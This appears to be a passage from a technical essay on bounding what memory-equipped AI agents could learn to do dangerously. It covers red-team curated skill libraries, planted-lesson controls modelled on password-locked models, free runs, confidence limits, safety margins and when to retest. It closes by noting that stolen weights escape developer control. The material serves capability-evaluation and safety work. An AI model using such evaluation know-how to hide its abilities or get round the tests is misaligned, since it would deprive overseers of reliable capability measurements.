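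Continued learning can also destroy good notes. Guo and colleagues told six models to find problems in expert skills and improve the text, thirty times in a row, without giving them any tasks, results or judgements. Each model then used its own rewritten skills on SkillsBench, with one skill per task. The pass rate had fallen by 7.1 points after the first rewrite, 10.9 after the fifth and 14.6 after the thirtieth.

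Thirty rewrites removed nearly all the benefit of the skills on two sets of questions, one about logic and one about medical calculations. Accuracy on the logic questions fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as with no skill. Accuracy on the medical questions fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models reached without help.

Guo and colleagues then found that the models had mostly kept the expert's points that they already knew and deleted those that they didn't. To estimate what each model already knew, they used the ten skills it had written without seeing the expert's version. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the expert's points that appeared in all ten skills had survived, compared with only 23.1% of those that appeared in none.

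To test whether this caused the decline, the researchers restored the lost material. On SkillsBench, restoring what only the expert had supplied recovered 8.8 points of the 14.6-point decline. Restoring the rest recovered 4.4 points, and restoring everything recovered 10.2.

This setting was harsher than most real uses, where an agent at least sees what its tools return. Still, the results suggest that during continued learning, the agent should get all the feedback that the accumulation budget, B, allows, and the team should protect the expert's points from deletion. But some of the expert's advice may be wrong, as the accountant's first rule about duplicate receipts was, and an agent that can't edit it would be stuck with it. The team can therefore run two versions, one in which the agent may only add notes and one in which it may change everything.

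The procedure could look like this:

1. Save the curated state as copy 0.
2. Let the agent work through practice tasks with the feedback that B allows, and save a copy of its memory every 50 tasks.
3. Score every copy, including copy 0, on practice tasks that the agent hasn't seen.
4. Freeze the best copy and run the final test with it.

Suppose the accountant's till library starts at 62%, reaches 70% after 50 tasks and 78% after 100, then falls to 58% after 200 because the agent has rewritten the rule about refunds. Scoring only copy 0 would put the ceiling 16 points too low, and scoring only the last copy would put it 20 points too low. Including copy 0 keeps harmful practice from lowering the result below what the red team achieved by hand, apart from noise. If the last copy scores highest, the agent was probably still improving, and the team should continue until practice stops helping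 or B runs out.

### A planted lesson as a positive control

Each of these checks looks for a particular fault. The team also needs to know whether its whole method can find a useful lesson when there is one. The planted lesson suggested earlier, modelled on the password-locked experiments, could test this, and a proposed version follows.

A separate group builds a harmless task that the agent nearly always fails but one short lesson makes easy. For example, the group might write a booking program that silently ignores any change made within a second of the previous one. The agent updates the bookings correctly 2% of the time without help, and 86% of the time with a note telling it to wait a second between changes. The lesson must be one the agent could learn within B, in this case by reading the bookings back after each change.

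The group then mixes this task in with the others, and the red team works on it with its usual methods and hours. The team mustn't know which task contains the planted lesson, or it will search harder than usual. If P(∅) is the success rate with no notes, P(k) the rate with the known lesson and P(c) the rate with the team's library, the share of the possible gain that the team recovered is

[P(c) − P(∅)] / [P(k) − P(∅)]

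If the library brings the agent to 65%, the team has recovered 63 of a possible 84 points, or 75%. If the library recovers almost nothing, the team can find where the method failed by checking whether the notes contain the lesson the agent needed. If they don't, the team needs more time, other authors or closer reading of the transcripts. If they do, the problem is in how the agent loads or uses the notes.

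One planted lesson proves little, so the group should make many of different kinds. Some should involve silent failures, some should contradict expert advice, and some should reward methods too tedious for a person to use. A team that finds all 20 planted lessons could still be missing up to 14% of such lessons, at 95% confidence. To bring that figure below 5%, it would have to find 59 out of 59.

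Redwood Research describes two limits of stress tests with password-locked models that apply here too. The testers create the weakness on purpose, so it may differ from natural ones. They can also check only for abilities that someone already knows how to bring out. Similarly, someone has to think of each planted lesson, so the control is weakest for the strange strategies that worry Clymer. The group can partly correct for this by planting tricks that other agents discovered and that surprised people reading the transcripts.

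A good result on the control is therefore only moderate evidence that the real notes are complete, while a bad result is much more informative. If the team overlooks the one-second delay in a simple booking program, its 6% result on the dangerous tasks shouldn't count as an upper limit until it has improved its method and passed the control with new lessons.

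## Calibrating against free runs and reading the result

Planted lessons only test whether a red team can find tricks that somebody already knows. To test whether an agent left to itself would find something better, evaluators have to let several agents build their own memories within the accumulation budget, B, and count how many ever beat the curated state.

### Setting up the free runs

In each run, the agent starts with an empty memory and works through practice tasks with only the tools and feedback that B allows. As with practice from the curated state, the evaluators save copies of its memory along the way, freeze them and test each on held-out tasks. They use one set of attempts to choose the best copy and a second set to score it.

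Without the second set, the score would be partly luck. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) checked 16 runs in which a program repeatedly revised an agent's skills or prompts and kept whichever version scored higher. The agents gained 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points on the scores used to choose between versions. When the researchers retested every version with eight attempts per task instead of one, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

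A curated library that a red team picked from many drafts can have an inflated score for the same reason. This is worse than a lucky free run, which wastes time on a false alarm, because an inflated curated score can hide that a free run has done better. Both scores need to be measured again on fresh attempts.

Evaluators should also repeat each free run with the agent's memory switched off, to see what the memory contributed. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used this design for personal assistants. It gave each agent sequences of about eight related tasks and cleared the conversation between tasks, so the agent could improve only through what it had saved. Turning memory on raised the overall scores of GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 by 0.13 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks that required reusing a multi-step technical procedure, the gain was only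 0.03 to 0.12. Many dangerous tasks are probably closer to these procedural tasks, so a large average gain in remembering facts and preferences is weak evidence of how much memory would help with them.

The agents must use the same memory system they will have in deployment, because results differ widely between systems. In *SkillGLoW* (2026), an agent that grouped its skills by type of procedure gained an average of 17.2 points on long, complex tasks and improved in all 12 runs. In *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), skills drawn from an agent's own long tasks lowered its average reward from 0.417 to 0.370. The agent had read a skill in only 20 of the 44 attempts that the researchers could inspect.

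One free run is far too few, because results can vary widely from run to run. In 1,030 independent runs of seven self-improvement methods, Zeng and colleagues found that the standard deviation between runs of the same method ranged from 0 to 12.3 points after they removed scoring noise. Some systems are steadier. *ERSkill* (2026) reports five runs of a method for searching an agent's memory, in which the standard deviation was always less than 6.4% of the mean. The spread differs between systems, so evaluators have to measure it for their own agent.

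The red team must freeze its library before it sees any free run. If it copies a discovery from a free run into the notes, the notes will match that run, and only new runs can test the improved notes.

### What it means if no run beats the curated state

Suppose each free run has a chance p of beating the curated state. Then n independent runs all fall short with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that probability drops to 5%:

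p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true chance were any higher, n clean runs would have been less than 5% likely. The table also gives the chance that the next run beats the best free run so far.

| Free runs, none of which beat the curated state | 95% upper limit on the chance that a further run does | Chance that a further run sets a new record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 9.1% |
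| 20 | 13.9% | 4.8% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 1.7% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 0.3% |

The last column is 1/(n + 1). If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the best, ignoring ties. If the first 20 runs all fail to beat the curated state, the next run can beat it only by being the best of the 21. The chance of getting 20 clean runs followed by one that beats the curated state is therefore at most 1 in 21. That figure is an average over many repeats of the whole experiment. The 13.9% is more cautious and is meant for evaluators who have done the experiment once and want to know how high the true rate could be.

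Doctors use the same formula for small trials. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of a drug that causes hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive an added protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless. The same caution applies to 20 free runs, because if one run in ten would discover a useful trick, all 20 would miss it about 12% of the time.

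The usual textbook formula, based on the normal distribution, fails badly here, giving an interval from 0% to 0% for 0 events in 20 runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 tasks.

Nuclear engineers have long run a computer model of a reactor 59 times with randomly varied inputs and taken the worst result, which is at or above the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. By the same reasoning, the best of 59 free runs is a ceiling on 95% of runs of that length, also with 95% confidence. This method needs no red team, but at 500 practice tasks per run, it takes 29,500 tasks before any scoring starts.

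The worst result in 59 runs also varies a lot from one set of runs to the next. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, simulated a thousand sets of 59 runs from the same distribution. The highest values of the sets ranged from 22 to 132. They recommend counting the runs that stay within the safety limit, which for an agent means counting the free runs that stay below the danger threshold.

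*Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) recommends using the fourth-highest result of 153 runs for a reactor code at Idaho National Laboratory, because it is more repeatable. Evaluators can use the same method to allow for a few exceptions. They can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of free runs stay below the curated state if none of 59 runs beats it, at most one of 93, at most two of 124, or at most three of 153. They must choose the number of runs in advance, because a team that extends a 59-run test to 93 after seeing one exception gives itself two chances to pass.

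All these figures assume independent runs. Copies of an agent that share a store count as one run, and results from agents that do the same practice tasks in the same order only support a claim about those tasks in that order. The evaluators should vary the tasks and their order as much as they would vary in real use.

### An invented example

Imagine 40 held-out tasks, all concerning one kind of harm. The evaluators would call the agent dangerous if it could solve 20 of them. They do 20 free runs of 500 practice tasks and get these results:

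| What the agent starts with | Tasks solved out of 40 |
|---|---|
| No memory | 5 |
| The full curated state | 17 |
| The curated state without items the agent couldn't have found ("stripped") | 13 |
| The memory from the best of 20 free runs | 12 |

No free run beat either version of the curated state, so with 95% confidence, at most 13.9% of such runs would. No free run reached the threshold of 20 either, so the same limit applies to the share that would reach it.

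However, the margin over the stripped state is only one task. If the agent had a 30% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation of its total would be about 2.9 tasks, so the difference between 12 and 13 could easily be due to chance. Averaging ten attempts at every task would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.9.

The totals also don't show which tasks the agent solved. Three of the tasks it failed in the stripped state were each solved in at least one free run. Counting every task solved in the stripped state or in any free run gives a per-task maximum of 13 + 3 = 16. The agent didn't solve all 16 with any single memory, but it might collect all the necessary notes in a longer run.

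Suppose the full curated state also solves those three tasks. They then account for three of the four tasks in the difference between its score of 17 and the stripped score of 13. The red team had decided that the agent couldn't solve those four without private knowledge, but it was wrong about three, since agents solved them in free runs. The red team should read those agents' notes to see whether they found the same facts or solved the tasks another way, and correct its labels.

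First, though, it has to check that the three successes weren't luck. The stripped state failed on 27 tasks. If the agent had a 1% chance of solving each one by luck in any attempt, 20 free runs would together solve about five of them. Zeng and colleagues met the same problem when they tested 100 agent-written skills. The average success rate was 49.2%, and choosing the best skill for each task raised it to 61.8%. But only a little over 3 points of that rise exceeded what they would have expected by chance if all 100 skills were equally good.

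The remedy is to freeze each memory that produced a surprise success and give the agent ten more attempts at that task with it. If the success was a 1% fluke, the agent would have only about a one in ten chance of succeeding again in those ten attempts. If the memory gives the agent a 60% chance per attempt, it would almost never fail all ten. The agent in the stripped state also needs more attempts at the tasks it missed, since it may have been unlucky. Suppose the agent repeats all three successes and nothing else changes, so the maximum stays at 16.

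### Why 16 out of 40 isn't low enough

The agent's score of 16 is below the threshold of 20, but the 40 tasks are only a sample of the harmful things it might try. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from "generalized accuracy", which covers the wider range of similar tasks. An inability argument depends on generalized accuracy. The exact 95% interval for 16 out of 40 is about 25% to 57%, which includes the 50% threshold. An agent that could solve half of all such tasks would solve 16 or fewer in a random set of 40 about 13% of the time.

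Suppose the evaluators write another 120 tasks, repeat the tests, and get the same proportion, 64 out of 160. The interval then ends at about 48%, so it excludes the threshold. An agent that could solve half of all such tasks would score this low less than 1% of the time.

| Result | Proportion | Upper end of exact 95% interval | Excludes 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 40 | 32.5% | 49% | Yes |
| 16 of 40 | 40% | 57% | No |
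| 64 of 160 | 40% | 48% | Yes |

The first row gives the score for the stripped state alone. A developer that reported only this score could claim to have ruled out the agent reaching the threshold, but the three tasks from the free runs would disprove that claim.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval, whose upper end would be about 55% for 16 of 40. The conclusion is the same with either method, and a slightly too wide interval is acceptable for a safety limit.

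More attempts at the original 40 tasks would measure the agent's skill at those tasks more precisely, but wouldn't show how well it does on others, as 120 new tasks would. Four variants of each task would be more informative than repeated attempts but less informative than new tasks, because an agent that can solve one variant can usually solve the rest.

Using more held-out tasks doesn't reduce the other uncertainty. After 20 free runs, the evaluators still can't rule out that up to 13.9% of runs beat the curated state. They need more free runs to lower that limit.

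### How much room to leave for later improvement

A result of 48% against a threshold of 50% leaves almost no room for error. The agent may get better prompts or tools after the test, and the red team may have missed something.

In 2024, METR, formerly called ARC Evals, published measurements of how much such changes can add. It used 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as building a small web server or fixing a faulty one. The raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on about 5%. After further training by OpenAI, the June 2023 version reached 30%, a gain of 26 points before rounding. METR then improved the agent with better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, a gain within the margin of error.

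METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a well-trained model dramatically more capable by changing the software around it, though it expected that substantial gains remained. Its tasks allowed only one submission, with no feedback for a later try, so the 8 points leave out the kind of learning that a memory makes possible.

Newer estimates vary much more. On SkillsBench, an agent gained 27 points when Zhang, Zhu and colleagues let it practise and revise its own skills. Zeng and colleagues re-examined some of the largest gains reported for other methods and found that many came from quirks in the grading, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions usually recovered about 90% of the gain. When the researchers repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

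The plausible gain from better text ranges from about 1 point to more than 25, depending on the tasks, so a developer can't take its margin from another benchmark. It could estimate one by giving a second team a few weeks to improve the agent on the developer's own proxy tasks. Until it has that estimate, METR's 8 points would be a reasonable minimum. In the invented example, that minimum would require the upper end of the interval to be at or below 42%. To meet that limit, the agent could solve at most 54 of the 160 tasks, but it solved 64.

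The margin only has to cover changes that can happen before the next test. A developer that freezes the model and harness for three months can justify a smaller margin than one that updates them every week. Developers' published policies don't always make clear which changes the margin covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 25% for how its framework accounts for later enhancements, because the framework mentioned a safety buffer without explaining which enhancements it covered or how the developer had forecast them.

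### Why short runs can't vouch for long deployments

The statistics above apply only to runs of the length the evaluators tested. If an agent will do 5,000 tasks before a wipe, 20 free runs of 100 tasks each are a poor guide, even though they add up to 2,000 tasks.

Some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent needs two tricks in sequence, and at each stage it has a 1 in 1,000 chance per task of finding the next one. An agent would find both in only about 0.5% of 100-task runs, so evaluators who did 20 runs would probably never see it happen. But about 96% of agents deployed for 5,000 tasks would find both, and would probably outperform every run the evaluators saw.

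The evaluators can get some warning by lengthening the runs in steps and scoring each memory after 125, 250 and 500 tasks. In the invented example, suppose the best run solves 8, then 10, then 12 of the 40 held-out tasks. At two more per doubling, it would pass the stripped state's 13 at 1,000 tasks and reach 16 at 2,000. This is only an extrapolation, but it is a good reason to test again before letting the agent keep its memory beyond 500 tasks. If the best score had been 12 at all three lengths, the evaluators would have some evidence of a plateau, though a rare discovery could still end it.

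They should watch the spread between runs as well as the average. In the 16 runs that Zeng and colleagues retested, average performance hardly improved, but the runs diverged. They all began from the same text, and by the last round the standard deviation between them was roughly 2 to 5 points, depending on the method and model. If that continues, the best runs can improve while the average stays flat.

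Cumulative accuracy, the average over all tasks so far, is also misleading. *Homer* (2026) uses it to track an agent that answers questions about long videos and updates its skills after every 64 questions. This average can show whether the skills helped overall, but it responds slowly to change. An agent that succeeds on 10% of its first 500 tasks and 30% of the next 100 has a cumulative accuracy of only 13%, although its current success rate has tripled.

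Nobody knows how many rounds of practice are enough. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues stopped after two because of cost. Their agent never solved 23 of the tasks, either alone or with human-written skills. With its own skills, the agent reached about 20% on those tasks after one round and 40% after two. A free run that stopped after the first round would have missed half of that improvement.

If the budget allows only a few long runs, the evaluators can take all 20 runs to 500 tasks and then continue some of them to 2,000. They should continue the best few and some others chosen at random, because a slow starter may have found the first of two tricks that are useful together. Even if none of five long runs shows a late rise, the upper limit on the chance of one is still 45%, so five runs are more useful for revealing a late rise than for ruling one out. Alternatively, the operator can limit the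 deployment to the tested length.

### What each result allows a developer to claim

In this table, "fails" means the whole interval for the agent's score, plus the safety margin, is below the danger threshold, and "succeeds" means the score reaches it.

| Result | What the developer may claim | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails with the full curated state, and no free run beats it | Within B, this agent is unlikely to learn the dangerous task alone. The claim must include the upper limit from the number of runs. | Enforce B in use, for example by wiping the memory on schedule, and repeat the test when conditions change |
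| The agent succeeds, but only with items it couldn't have found | The agent is dangerous in the hands of someone who can supply those items. A claim about what it can learn alone rests on the stripped score and the free runs. | Have outsiders check the labels, search the agent's notes for those items in use, and restrict who can install skills |
| The agent succeeds without those items | No inability claim. The test hasn't shown that the agent would get there alone, but it can't rule this out. | Rely on safeguards, or reduce B and test again |
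| A free run beats the curated state | The curated score isn't yet a reliable ceiling. If the free run also reaches the threshold, the agent can learn the dangerous task alone. | Retest that memory, find out what the red team missed, improve the library, and do new free runs |

If more than one row applies, the developer should follow the most cautious one. A score below the threshold fits none of the first three rows if its interval includes the threshold. The invented agent is in this position with 40 tasks, so the developer can only claim that a larger test is needed. With 160 tasks, the interval excludes the threshold, but the agent still doesn't qualify for the first row because the interval is too close to the threshold to allow for the 8-point margin.

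The last row needs some judgement. A claim at the 95% level allows 5% of free runs to beat the curated state, so one exception in 20 doesn't disprove it, though it raises the upper limit from 13.9% to 21.6%. Four exceptions would occur less than 2% of the time if the claim were true, so they are good evidence against it.

The right fix also depends on how the free run won. A small lead spread over many tasks suggests that the agent is generally more reliable with its own notes, and rewriting the library in the style of those notes may be enough. If the lead comes from one trick, the red team should ask why nobody thought of it and look for others like it, because adding that one trick to the library would fix only the mistake that the free runs revealed.

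### What to disclose

Readers can't judge a ceiling from its score alone. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 171 results from nine papers on self-improving agents. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six were averages over more than one run of the method. NIST is still developing guidance and, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, asked for comments on a first draft that covers both language models and agents.

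In addition to the red team's hours and the details of its library, a report on a curated-state test should give:

- the model and harness versions, and every part of B
- the scores with no memory, the full curated state and the stripped state, for each kind of harm
- the number of free runs planned, started, finished and discarded, with reasons for any that are missing
- the score of every free run at every checkpoint, and the number of attempts behind each score
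- the tasks that a free run solved and the curated state didn't, described in general terms if the details are dangerous
- the interval, the method used to calculate it, the safety margin and the threshold
- the date or number of tasks after which the claim expires

The report should keep repeated runs separate from repeated attempts. A hundred attempts with one memory can measure that memory well, but they can't show what another free run would produce. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), which studies medical agents, uses one letter for the number of times the whole skill-improvement process was repeated and another for the number of test attempts within each repetition. In three repetitions, its full method answered 8, 10 and 10 more questions correctly than simple rewriting.

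It also helps to report how the agents used their memories. *SkillFlow* (2026) gives the number of skills each agent stored and the share of tasks in which it used at least one. If the free-run agents stored 200 skills and opened them in 3% of tasks, the runs were a weak test of the ceiling, and a small repair to the harness could change the result.

### When to repeat the test

The whole test must be repeated for each new model, because the model may follow the old notes differently, invent better ones, or solve tasks that its predecessor couldn't. The red team can start from the old library but shouldn't assume it is still the best, and the old free runs no longer count.

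A new harness also requires new scores. Changes to tools may deserve more attention than additions to the skill library. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), moving from a few relevant skills to a growing collection had almost no effect on agents' average performance, whereas a growing collection of tools did affect it. But a single new skill could contain the one step an agent lacks, so someone should compare new skills with the list of items the red team considered out of reach.

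A new source of feedback can make a previously unreachable lesson easy to learn. For example, if the operator adds a program that warns about empty export files, an agent can learn from a mistake it never used to notice. The evaluators then have to repeat the free runs and relabel the items, even though the model and the notes haven't changed.

If separate copies start to share a memory store, the old free runs cover only a tiny part of the new budget, so the evaluators need new runs in which many copies write to it. Giving the agent internet access or extending the time between wipes also takes it outside B.

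Some triggers come from the deployment. The operator can periodically copy an agent's memory into the test environment and score it. If the copied memory scores higher than the curated state, or contains an item the red team had labelled unreachable, the developer should withdraw the claim until it has investigated.

All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the agent. Redwood Research points out that periodic testing lets a developer notice and respond to new abilities only while the software is secure on the developer's servers. If someone steals the weights, the developer can't inspect the thief's memory files, enforce a wipe or withdraw the agent when a later test goes badly.
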